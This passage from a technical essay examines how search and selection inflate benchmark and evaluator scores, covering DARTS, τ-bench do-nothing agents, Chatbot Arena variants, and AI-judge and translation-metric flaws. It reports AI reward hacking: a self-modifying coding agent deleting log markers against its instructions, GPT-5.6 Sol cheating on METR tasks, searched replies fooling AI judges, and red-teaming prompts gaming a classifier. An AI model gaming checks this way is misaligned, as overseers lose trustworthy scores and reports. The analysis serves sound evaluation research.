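$$\Phi\left(\frac{(S-S_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-g_3S+\frac{g_4-1}{4}S^2}}\right).$$

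Here $T$ is the number of returns, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $g_3$ is the skewness of the returns, and $g_4$ is their kurtosis, which is 3 for normal returns. Occasional large losses increase the denominator and so weaken the evidence for a strategy with a high ratio.

Suppose someone tests 100 strategies on five years of daily prices and the best has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5. If it were the only strategy tested, $S_0$ would be 0 and the formula would give more than 99.9%. But the best of 100 worthless strategies would have a ratio of about 1.1 by luck, and with $S_0 \approx 1.1$ the formula gives about 80%.

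The user has to report $N$ honestly, including every strategy tried and abandoned. $N$ should also count only independent tries, and that number is hard to judge when most strategies are small variations on a few ideas. The same difficulty arises when a company submits many variants of a model to a leaderboard, or when an automated researcher reports only its best random seed.

### Independent sampling as a baseline for search

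Generating many candidates independently and keeping the best is a search procedure, and a useful baseline for more elaborate ones. An evolutionary search that alters its better programs should find better candidates than independent sampling with the same compute. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* with three systems that resemble AlphaEvolve.

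Researchers usually compare such systems by the number of programs they generate. This favours evolution, which uses longer prompts that include the current program and some earlier ones, while the prompt for an independent program needs only a description of the task. Oved and colleagues found that each evolved program took about six times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes) as an independent one. They compared the two approaches on five tasks, using 600 evolutionary runs and 8,000 independent programs for each task.

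When both methods used the same number of tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of system and task, and independent sampling was slightly ahead in one. Evolution won by 23–28% in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem of arranging points in a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle. Oved and colleagues suggest that solutions to this problem can be improved in many successive steps, so it helps to keep editing a good program.

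Evolution's average advantage over sampling was about 9% with equal numbers of programs and 7% with equal numbers of tokens, a smaller difference than the paper's title suggests. The comparison stopped while evolution was still improving and sampling had nearly levelled off on most tasks, so a larger budget would probably favour evolution. The result also depends on the language model. On one task, evolution beat sampling by 53–59% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the two were roughly level with GPT-5 mini.

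Checking the winners had a much larger effect. On a task that involved scheduling 300 database transactions, one evolutionary system at first appeared to beat sampling by a factor of five, but its best program scheduled only three of them. After Oved and colleagues removed such programs, the advantage fell to 2%.

They also counted how often a run's best program failed a direct check of whether it had done the whole task. This happened in 3 of 120 runs on the scheduling task and 22 of 120 on a task about running language-model servers. It never happened in 240 runs on two mathematical tasks whose evaluators check the output properly. These were ordinary searches, so the counts are better evidence of how often this happens than anecdotes are, although they cover only five tasks.

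Keeping the best of many runs makes a rare exploit much more likely to reach the user. If one run in 40 ends with an exploit that outscores every legitimate program, someone who does 40 runs and keeps the best has a 64% chance of reporting an exploit.

### Why reused test sets have held up

Thousands of researchers have used the same standard test sets for years to decide which machine learning methods to keep. In principle, this reuse could inflate scores far more than the best-of-$N$ formula implies. For example, if 1,000 coin-flippers take a test of 5,000 cases, and every coin-flipper that scores below 50% has its answers reversed, their majority vote scores about 64% on the same cases, compared with 52% for the best single coin-flipper. On a test of 50 cases, the vote would almost always get every case right, but it would still be right only half the time on new cases.

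The evidence from practice is much more encouraging. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two popular collections of labelled images, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3–15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11–14 on ImageNet, which they attribute to slightly harder images in the new sets. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and gains on the old tests came with slightly larger gains on the new ones. If researchers had mainly been selecting on noise, the newest models should have lost most of their lead.

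In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors could repeatedly check their scores on one set of cases, while a separate set decided the final ranking. Scores on the two sets usually agreed closely, and there was little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Part of the explanation is the size of the tests. The standard ImageNet test has 50,000 images. If 1,000 models each had a true accuracy of 75% and independent errors, the best would score only about 0.6 points too high, while real progress over the decade was more than 20 points. The models' errors are also correlated. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) found that ImageNet models agree with each other much more than their accuracies alone would predict. If the noise in any two scores has a correlation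 of $\rho$, the overstatement is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it.

Researchers also build their models from training data and use the test mostly to choose among them, so they have much less opportunity than the voting coin-flippers to fit the test's peculiarities. These reasons don't apply to a search that scores thousands of varied programs on a few dozen cases and uses every score to decide what to try next.

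## Automated selection of AI systems

Developers also use search to choose AI systems. The candidates can be layouts for a neural network, programs that let a language model use tools, or finished models ranked on a leaderboard. The oldest of these is neural architecture search, in which a program selects the operations a network applies and how they are connected.

### How DARTS turns a choice into a mixture

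Early architecture searches trained thousands of networks separately, and one evolutionary search used 3,150 GPU days. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) cut this to a few GPU days by training all the candidates together.

DARTS designs a cell, a small block that the final network repeats many times. Each connection in the cell needs one operation from a list. A convolution combines neighbouring values using learned numbers, for example, while a skip connection passes its input through unchanged. During the search, DARTS uses a weighted mixture of all the operations on the list:

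$$\bar o(x)=\sum_{o}p_o\,o(x),\qquad p_o=\frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'}e^{\alpha_{o'}}}.$$

The shares $p_o$ add up to 1, and the program can change them gradually by adjusting the numbers $\alpha$. It looks for

$$\min_\alpha L_{\text{val}}(w^*(\alpha),\alpha),\qquad w^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_w L_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha),$$

where $w$ stands for the learned numbers inside the operations, and $L_{\text{train}}$ and $L_{\text{val}}$ are the errors on training and validation data. Solving this exactly would mean training the network fully for every $\alpha$, so DARTS alternates between one small step on $w$ and one on $\alpha$. At the end it keeps the operations with the largest shares, deletes the rest, and trains the resulting network from scratch.

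The list of candidate operations includes "zero", which outputs nothing. Liu and colleagues exclude it from the final choice because giving it a larger share only shrinks the mixture's output, and a later normalisation step cancels the shrinkage. This removes one trivial candidate, but the search could still select skip connections.

### Cells full of skip connections

Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, ran DARTS with its original settings on four shortened lists of operations and three image datasets. On three of the lists, skip connections filled almost the whole cell. Those lists contained only operations from the original list, so the collapse did not depend on a deliberately planted bad option. The fourth list did include one, offering only a convolution or random noise, and on CIFAR-10 DARTS selected noise for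 five of the cell's eight operations.

A skip connection has no trainable weights, so a cell made of skips is close to a null candidate. The complete network can still learn through its other layers. On CIFAR-10, the networks with skip-filled cells classified about 95% of images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so a user who compared them only with guessing would not have noticed a problem.

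The mixture helps to explain how this can happen. Suppose the ideal output of a connection is $x+c$, the input plus a small correction. If the skip has share $p$, the convolution can learn to produce $x+c/(1-p)$, and the mixture is then exactly right:

$$p\,x+(1-p)\left(x+\frac{c}{1-p}\right)=x+c.$$

This works for any $p$ below 1, so the validation error is the same whether the skip's share is 10% or 90%. If the share ends above one half, DARTS keeps only the skip, although it scored the mixture of the two, and deletes the convolution, which contained everything the connection had learned.

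One likely reason the skip's share rises is that a skip is useful from the start, while a convolution begins with random numbers and learns more slowly when its share is small. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Zela and colleagues found that DARTS often chose good cells early and later replaced them with worse ones.

### Early stopping by curvature

The effect was clearest in a search with only 81 possible networks, all of which had already been tested. DARTS found one close to the best, but after about 40 passes through the data its choices got worse, although the validation error of the mixture it was training did not rise. In the larger searches, the validation error kept falling while the test error of the chosen network rose. Cawley and Talbot had found the same pattern when tuning classifiers.

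Zela and colleagues traced the failure to how sharply the validation error rises when $\alpha$ moves away from its best value. Near a minimum, a move of $\Delta$ raises the error by about

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives and $\lambda_{\max}$ its largest eigenvalue. Deleting all but the strongest operations is a large move, so it is safest when $\lambda_{\max}$ is small. The formula is accurate only for small moves, but the measurements support it. Among 24 networks from one of the lists, the correlation between $\lambda_{\max}$ and test error was 0.87, and deletion never caused a large loss of accuracy when $\lambda_{\max}$ was low.

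Stopping training when the validation error stops improving, as programmers often do, does not help if the search is minimising that error itself. Zela and colleagues instead use a rule that uses no test data. They stop when $\lambda_{\max}$, averaged over several passes through the data, has risen by more than a third in five passes, and then return the cell from before the rise.

### Random search as a baseline

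They also compared DARTS with a random search that trains one large shared network, uses it to score randomly chosen cells, and keeps the best. For two of the lists, the table shows each method's test error from the run with the lowest validation error out of four.

| Operations on the list | Images | DARTS | DARTS with early stopping | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, skip | CIFAR-10 | 4.85% | 3.26% | 3.66% |
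| Convolution, skip | CIFAR-100 | 26.05% | 23.25% | 21.21% |
| Convolution, skip | SVHN | 3.53% | 2.60% | 2.72% |
| Convolution, noise | CIFAR-10 | 7.20% | 3.71% | 8.07% |
| Convolution, noise | CIFAR-100 | 22.85% | 21.26% | 28.19% |
| Convolution, noise | SVHN | 3.05% | 2.51% | 3.46% |

Across the four lists of operations, random search beat ordinary DARTS in all nine comparisons without noise and lost all three with noise. Random search scores each cell separately, so it doesn't credit a skip connection with the contribution of a neighboring convolution. When the list includes noise, good random cells are rare because a cell with eight operations has only a 1 in 256 chance of avoiding it. Early stopping improved DARTS in all 12 comparisons and put it ahead of random search in nine.

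Zela and colleagues recommend running four searches with different strengths of regularisation, which discourages extreme values of $w$, and keeping the best result. On the original full list, this approach did no better than DARTS on CIFAR-10, the data set on which Liu and colleagues had developed DARTS. On CIFAR-100, it cut the test error from 20.6% to 18.0%. A search method that looks sound on the data its designers used can therefore fail on similar data.

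### Scores that mostly count parameters

Some researchers score each network without training it. Abdelfattah and colleagues tested several such scores in *Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS* (2021). One of them, synflow, makes all the network's weights positive, feeds in an input of ones, and adds up how much each weight contributes to the output. Because synflow uses no data, it gives a network the same score for a set of animal photographs whether their labels are correct or shuffled.

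Larger networks are usually more accurate on the standard tests, so a score can look informative just because it favours size. The number of parameters is therefore a natural baseline to compare other scores against. *A Deeper Look at Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS* (White et al., 2022) found that parameter count was competitive with much more elaborate scores. Comparing only networks of equal size would show whether a score measures anything besides size.

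### An agent that does nothing

An agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents as customer-service staff for an airline and an online shop. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent can look up and change records in a database. At the end, the evaluator compares the database with the state it should be in.

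In some tasks, a customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent that sends only empty replies also leaves it unchanged. This do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks.

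*Holistic Agent Leaderboard (2025)* gives airline results for 14 configurations of models from that period, all using the same agent program. At least seven scored below 38%. The table normalises some of these scores, using the do-nothing agent as the baseline.

| Agent | Tasks passed | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44% | 0.10 |
| Does nothing | 38% | 0 |
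| GPT-5, medium setting | 30% | −0.13 |
| o3, medium setting | 20% | −0.29 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10% | −0.45 |

As with Finley's forecasts, an agent with a negative score can still be useful. GPT-5 may have helped several customers with permitted requests, which the do-nothing agent can never do. Reporting results for permitted and forbidden requests separately would show this difference. The evaluator could also require an agent to look up the ticket before refusing a request and to tell the customer why it refused.

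Zhu and colleagues wrote the do-nothing agent to test the score, and no search returned it. A search could reach it gradually, though. If an agent passes a share $S$ of the tasks and then does nothing on a random share $r$ of them, its expected score becomes

$$(1-r)S+0.38\,r,$$

which rises with $r$ whenever $S$ is below 0.38. GPT-5 would rise from 30% to 34% by ignoring half its customers. A program that adjusts an agent's instructions to raise this score could therefore end up teaching a weak agent to refuse nearly everything.

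Zhu and colleagues examined ten benchmarks and found seven whose checks could misjudge whether an agent had done the task. In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that several widely used agent benchmarks could give high scores to agents that had not done the tasks. The exploits in these audits were also constructed deliberately, like the fixed replies that can get favorable verdicts from AI judges.

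*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability (2026)* still uses τ-bench and describes its database check as rigorous and deterministic. A deterministic check gives repeatable results, but it also passes a do-nothing agent every time on the same tasks with forbidden requests.

### A coding agent that modified its own logging

*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) has language-model coding agents build a customer-service agent for a client, then tests the result on held-out simulated customers. The coding agents experimented too little and tended to deliver the first design that ran. A builder that tries so few designs is unlikely to find an elaborate exploit, but it could still arrive at a trivial one, such as an agent that does nothing.

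*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more intensive search. It starts with one simple coding agent that rewrites its own program, while the underlying language model stays the same. The system tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps every version that can still edit code. Versions with high scores and few offspring are more likely to become parents.

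Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The best agent from that search also solved 28.9% of tasks on another benchmark, Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. With a newer language model than the one used during the search, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent with the same model. If the search had mainly exploited the scoring of SWE-bench, it would probably not have produced the gains on Polyglot and with the newer model.

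A separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues did produce an exploit. The language model sometimes wrote out a tool call and a made-up result as ordinary text, without running the tool. The researchers wanted the search to stop this. The agent's program placed special markers around each real tool call, and the evaluator counted a call as imitated if the same markers appeared in the model's own text. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to 1 point for avoiding imitations and, if there were none, up to 1 more for using tools whenever it called the model. The score was the average across tasks, so the maximum was 2.

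The search ran for 150 rounds. One agent reached a score of 1.67 by methods such as deleting invented tool calls from the text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers from the log, although its instructions forbade changing them. The evaluator then had no markers to count, so the exploit ranked first by score even though the model could still invent tool calls.

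The exploit was spontaneous, since Zhang and colleagues were trying to solve the problem and had hidden the checking code from the agents. They report that such exploits were more frequent when agents could see the code, but give no rates. Testing on more than three tasks would have measured the honest agents more precisely, but it would not have removed the exploit, which works on every task. The exploit was possible because each agent controlled the log that the evaluator read. If the sandbox that ran the tools had kept the log, no agent could have edited it by changing its own program.

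Later systems change how such a search picks parents. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems (2026)*, the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses a measure based on clades (an agent and its descendants). This could keep a search from discarding an agent that scores poorly but has good descendants. It would not by itself remove an exploit like the missing markers, because the descendants would inherit the altered log and score well too.

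### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people submit a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(s_B-s_A)/400}},$$

so a lead of 17 points means winning about 52% of votes.

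Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could test several unreleased variants in private and publish only one. They counted 27 such variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. A company can publish whichever variant scored highest, so its published score may partly reflect luck.

Two identical copies of a model, submitted under different names to measure the effect, scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. The test of identical copies is cleaner because any difference must be noise, but a gap of 17 points is unremarkable. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time.

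Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they report its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

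A rough calculation supports Arena's figure. For a model that wins about half its votes, the formula above implies a standard error of about $347/\sqrt n$ points after $n$ votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000. The highest-scoring of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high on average. If the published score combines those 3,000 votes with 3,000 new ones, the overstatement falls to about 7 points.

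*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, adds that the simulation mixes up luck with real differences between variants. If one variant really is better, helping a company find it is part of a benchmark's job. This is a fair criticism of the simulation, but a company that tests 27 variants can still outrank a rival that tests only one, even if the rival's models are better on average. The programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first public reply avoided this issue, and that hiding the other variants' scores makes it harder to judge how well a company builds models.

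Choosing the variant that voters prefer may also favour qualities that matter only on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a related benchmark. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% but brought limited benefit on other tasks. Arena responds that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result may not apply to the leaderboard.

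The paper has several authors from Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so both sides have an interest in the dispute. Meta did test variants privately, but Singh and colleagues could not see the variants' scores, so outsiders do not know how much Meta gained. Arena promised that if a company tested more than ten models at once, it would mark the score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. New votes remove the part of the advantage that comes from luck, but the company still benefits from having more variants to choose from.

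### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

An evaluator that detects an exploit still has to decide how to score it. METR, which tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model can complete it half the time. METR (2026) found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

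| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | – |

The estimates differ so much partly because there are few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Suppose a model honestly solves one of five such tasks, fails one and cheats on three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator leaves those tasks out. The time horizon depends on where the success rate crosses 50%, so the way an evaluator scores cheating on a few long tasks can change it greatly.

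Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, which may underestimate the model's ability, while scoring it as a success assumes the model could have. Leaving the attempt out assumes the task is typical of its length, which is doubtful if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck. Even the lowest estimate could be too high if METR missed some of the cheating.

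The rule for counting cheating can also change which model ranks first. METR had estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is below that figure if cheating counts as failure and above it under either of the other rules. An automatic procedure that accepted every passed test and picked the model with the longest time horizon would have rewarded the cheating.

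The model exploited loopholes without being asked to cheat, but METR's report does not show whether OpenAI's training had rewarded similar behaviour. METR considers none of the three estimates robust, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was probably not far beyond its best competitors. A better estimate would require closing the loopholes and rerunning the same tasks, with more long tasks added.

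## Automated selection of evaluators

No test suite can check whether an essay or a piece of advice is good, so developers often have a second language model grade it. A search can exploit this AI judge's score like any other. Developers usually choose the judge by how often its verdicts agree with people's. If they automate this choice, the procedure could pick a judge whose verdicts contain no information.

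### A fixed reply that outscored real models

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular benchmarks that use AI judges. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto show the judge two answers to the same instruction, one from the tested model and one from a reference model, and count how often the judge picks the tested model's answer. In MT-Bench, the judge gives each answer a mark from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval also reports a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's tendency to favour long answers.

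The candidates were null models, programs that give the same reply to every instruction. The researchers made one reply for each benchmark. They treated the benchmarks' instructions as secret and developed the replies on a public set of other instructions. They wrote a reply by hand, then improved it with a random search that changed the text and kept changes that made the judgement more favourable. The judge was always GPT-4-1106-Preview.

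| Benchmark | Instructions | Handwritten fixed reply | Fixed reply after search | Best verified model before October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 805 | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 500 | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, first-turn mark | 80 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Without the length correction, the AlpacaEval win rate after the search was 76.9%. The correction was meant to stop models from raising their scores by writing longer replies, but it added almost ten points to the score of a short reply that didn't answer any of the questions.

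As a control, Zheng and colleagues tried plainer fixed replies, such as a claim to meet every grading criterion. These won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval. A null baseline can therefore miss an exploit if the benchmark designer tries only obvious replies like these, because the baseline will be near zero and suggest no problem. However, the reply that won 86.5% of the time would make a poor baseline for ordinary models, because it would give the best verified model a normalised score of about −2.1 even though that model, unlike the reply, answers the questions.

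The search mattered even more with other judges. With two Llama 3 models as judges on AlpacaEval, the handwritten reply had a win rate of only 2.9% with the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.4% with the 70-billion-parameter one. After a longer random search, the win rates rose to 95.4% and 95.1%. The larger Llama judge had matched the majority view of human annotators 68.8% of the time, compared with 69.2% for GPT-4 and 65.7% for an individual person. Its agreement with people on ordinary answers therefore did not protect it against an answer that a search had selected for its effect on the judge.

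Zheng and colleagues tested two defences, and neither worked. The first was to keep the exact wording of the judge's prompt secret, but a reply developed on paraphrases of the prompt still had a 92.1% win rate with the smaller Llama judge. The second was a filter for improbable text. When set just loosely enough to let through every reference answer from GPT-4, it also let through the handwritten reply.

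The study shows that worthless candidates with very high scores exist, but the researchers deliberately searched for them, starting from text written for the purpose. It does not show that a developer who trains a model to score well with a judge will end up with one. The judges are also old (GPT-4-1106-Preview dates from November 2023), so the win rates don't carry over to current judges. The exploit also worked when the researchers added it to real answers from GPT-3.5, which is more worrying for an ordinary search. The win rates then started higher and rose above 90%, so a search that began with real answers could move toward the exploit without ever producing a useless answer.

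### Attack prompts that fooled the scorer

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) describes an ordinary search that exploited its evaluator. The search looked for varied prompts that make a language model respond unsafely, a form of red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The program keeps a grid of 100 cells, one for each combination of ten kinds of harm and ten styles of attack, and each cell holds the best prompt found so far. A language model rewrites an existing prompt to fit another cell, the target model responds, and an evaluator decides whether the new prompt replaces the one already in that cell.

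At first, the evaluator was a classifier, and the score was the probability it gave that the response was unsafe. In an account that Dharna and colleagues collected, Samvelyan recalls that the search found strange prompts that led to safe responses, which the classifier marked as unsafe. These prompts filled the grid, although they did not work as attacks.

When real successes are rare, even a classifier with a low false alarm rate can flag more false successes than real ones. A search makes this worse by rewriting the false successes into more prompts like them.

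The researchers switched to a judge that compares the responses to the old and new prompts and picks the more unsafe one. They later ran both versions and evaluated the results with Llama Guard, the classifier whose score the score-based version maximised, and with GPT-4, which neither version used. The score-based version had the higher success rate according to Llama Guard but the lower one according to GPT-4. GPT-4 served the same purpose as held-out data. This check works as long as the two evaluators make different mistakes.

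The comparison also has no maximum, so the grid continued to improve after every cell held a successful prompt. Llama Guard's probability cannot exceed 1, so once a prompt scored close to that, hardly anything could replace it and the grid stopped changing.

It is less clear whether comparing responses made the judge harder to fool. The version that compared responses used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model instead of Llama Guard, so the two versions differed in model as well as method. Two of the three benchmarks that Zheng and colleagues exploited also use comparisons.

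### Evaluators that copied labels or liked weddings

Dharna and colleagues describe two more unplanned exploits. ACES generates programming puzzles and tries to fill an archive with ones that need different combinations of skills. One language model writes each puzzle and another labels the skills it needs. In an experiment that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments to simple code claiming that the puzzle needed advanced skills. The labeller copied the claims, so the archive appeared to fill with varied puzzles. The researchers fixed this by showing the labeller only the code. The candidate had controlled part of what the evaluator read, as in the case of the coding agent that removed markers from its own log.

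The other case came closer to a null candidate. A team at OpenAI accidentally trained a language model too hard on a reward model that scored how positive a text was. The trained model turned every story into one about a wedding party, whatever the opening, and in at least one case it ended the story and began an unrelated one about a wedding. Paul Christiano, who led the work, suggested that the reward model was a weak predictor of sentiment and more confident about weddings than about other happy events. The tests used only openings from a set of fiction, so the collapse may have been less complete on other text.

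A judge's mistakes can also lead a search to select a mediocre candidate rather than a worthless one. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) describes a search for good prompts that uses an AI judge instead of human labels. One test searched for the best of 20 prompts whose accuracy was already known. With a perfect judge, the search found the best prompt by the fourth round. With the AI judge, the prompt it selected ranked about second on two tasks but stayed between sixth and eighth on a geometry task, apparently because the judge could not distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. A stronger judge improved the geometry result.

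### A judge that always approves

Suppose human reviewers accept 90 of a developer's 100 outputs, and the developer wants the judge that agrees with the reviewers most often. One candidate approves everything. Another approves 78 of the 90 acceptable outputs and rejects 8 of the 10 bad ones. A third rejects one output in ten at random.

| Judge | Agreement with reviewers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Always approves | 90% | 0 |
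| Checks the outputs | 86% | 0.46 |
| Rejects 10% at random | 82% on average | 0 on average |

A search that maximises agreement picks the judge that always approves, just as accuracy favoured the forecast that never predicted a tornado. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance, so the judge that checks the outputs scores highest.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour in chatbots, shows how little raw agreement reveals about a judge. Its judge agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of comparisons, less often than the always-approving judge above, but had a kappa of 0.71. Two humans agreed with each other 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. The judge's two figures imply that chance agreement was about 54%, so violations and non-violations were fairly balanced and a constant judge would have agreed only about 64% of the time.

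The damage appears when a developer uses the judge to compare systems. Let $q$ be the true share of a system's outputs that are acceptable, $H$ the share of acceptable outputs that the judge approves, and $F$ the share of bad outputs that it approves. The system's measured success rate is

$$Hq+F(1-q)=F+(H-F)\,q.$$

The measured difference between two systems is therefore the true difference multiplied by $H-F$, the judge's Peirce score. For the judge that checks the outputs, $H-F$ is 0.67, so two systems with true rates of 90% and 80% appear to have rates of 80% and 73%. For the judge that always approves, $H-F$ is zero and every system gets 100%. The formula assumes that $H$ and $F$ are the same for both systems, which is no longer true if one of them was found by a search that used this judge's verdicts.

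A judge can be partly degenerate in this way. *The RAT* (2026) examines a judge based on GPT-4o mini that graded answers to questions about documents. It approved most good answers but also many bad ones, so it overstated success rates. Adding many of its verdicts to 200 human labels helped less than adding a modest number of further human labels. The formula helps explain this result. If the judge shrinks a difference to two thirds of its true size, the developer needs roughly 2.25 times as many labels to detect it, and if $H-F$ is zero, no number of labels is enough.

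### Ties between translations

Machine translation researchers have studied how to select evaluators for longer than most other researchers. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual contest for metrics, which are programs that score translations. The organisers rank the metrics by how well their scores match those of human experts, so a flaw in the ranking method can put a bad metric near the top.

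*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) found such a flaw in the treatment of ties. Because translation systems have improved, experts now often find no errors in either of two translations and give both the same score. In the 2022 English–German data, 53% of pairs were tied. Most versions of Kendall's tau, the contest's usual measure, give a metric no credit for recognising a tie.

Suppose experts find 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2 errors in six translations. Metric A reports 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and metric B reports 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Of the 15 pairs of translations, A gets one wrong and B gets six wrong. B's errors come from giving different scores to equally good translations. But three versions of tau that WMT has used ignore pairs that the experts scored as tied, so they give B a perfect 1.0 and A only 0.78.

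One of these versions also counts every tie in the metric's scores as an error, so breaking ties at random raises a metric's result, even though it adds no information about the translations. This would have raised the result of the metric MaTESe from −0.46 to about 0.15.

The version that WMT used in 2021 and 2022 is undefined when a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, and the organisers left such sentences out of the average. A metric's average could therefore rise if it gave all translations of a difficult sentence the same score. Deutsch and colleagues showed this by rounding the scores of a leading metric, Metric-X, into a few wide bands, which raised its correlation by a large margin. Leaving these sentences out had also distorted the real ranking. On English–German, MaTESe came second and Metric-X fourth, but MaTESe was judged on 773 sentences and Metric-X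 on 1,133. Metric-X scored higher than MaTESe on those 773 sentences.

Deutsch and colleagues propose counting all pairs and giving credit for correct ties:

$$\text{pairwise accuracy}=\frac{\text{pairs in the right order}+\text{ties in both sets of scores}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Many metrics give scores with several decimal places and almost never produce an exact tie. To treat them fairly, a program finds the threshold for each metric that gives the highest accuracy, and counts any smaller difference between scores as a tie. The comparison also includes a constant metric as a null baseline, and the table adds a normalised score with the constant metric at 0.

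| Metric | Tau, 2021–2022 version (rank) | Pairwise accuracy (rank) | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 0.270 (4) | 0.605 (1) | 0.15 |
| MaTESe | 0.281 (2) | 0.582 (4) | 0.10 |
| REUSE | −0.074 (18) | 0.534 (17) | 0.00 |
| Constant | 0.000 (17) | 0.534 (18) | 0 |

The constant metric comes last under the new measure, as it should, but the best of the 17 real metrics makes only about 15% fewer errors. No metric can score below the constant one, because the program can always choose a threshold so large that every pair becomes a tie. This almost certainly happened to REUSE. Its scores were slightly negatively correlated with the experts' scores, so predicting an order would have lowered its accuracy, and its result matches the constant metric's to three decimal places. If so, an automatic adjustment made an evaluator nearly constant without anybody planning it. The adjustment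 did little harm because the ranking still put REUSE next to last.

### Metrics that never see the translation

Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, tested the ranking with "sentinel" metrics, which lack information needed to judge a translation. They trained three of these metrics to predict human scores. The first receives only the source sentence, so it gives every translation of that sentence the same score, regardless of quality. The second receives only a human reference translation, and the third receives only the translation being scored.

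The result depended on how the organisers combined the data. They could calculate one correlation over all the translations, or calculate one for each translation system or each source sentence and average them. The table gives ranks for Chinese–English in the 2023 contest. Metrics whose results did not differ significantly share a rank.

| Metric | All pooled | Averaged over systems | Averaged over sentences |
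|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sees only the translation | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Sees only the source | 4 | 3 | 14 (last) |
| Sees only the reference | 5 | 4 | 14 (last) |
| GEMBA-MQM | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| COMET | 9 | 12 | 4 |

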